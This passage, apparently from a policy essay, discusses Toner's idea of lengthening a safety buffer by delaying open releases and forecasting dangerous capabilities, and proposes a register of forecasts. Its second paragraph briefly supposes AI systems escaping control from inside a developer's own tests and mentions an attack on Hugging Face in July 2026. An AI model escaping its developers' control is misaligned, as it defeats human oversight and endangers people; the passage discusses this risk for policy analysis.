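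Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities before a model has them. A good forecast would let defenders start work before the model exists, so the register should also record each forecast and whether it came true. Otherwise, a testing body that warned about everything would always appear to have been early.

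Toner applies the idea only to misuse by people, not to AI systems that escape control. An open-weight lag offers no protection against such systems, because the danger can begin inside the developer's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, which left about two days to stop it.
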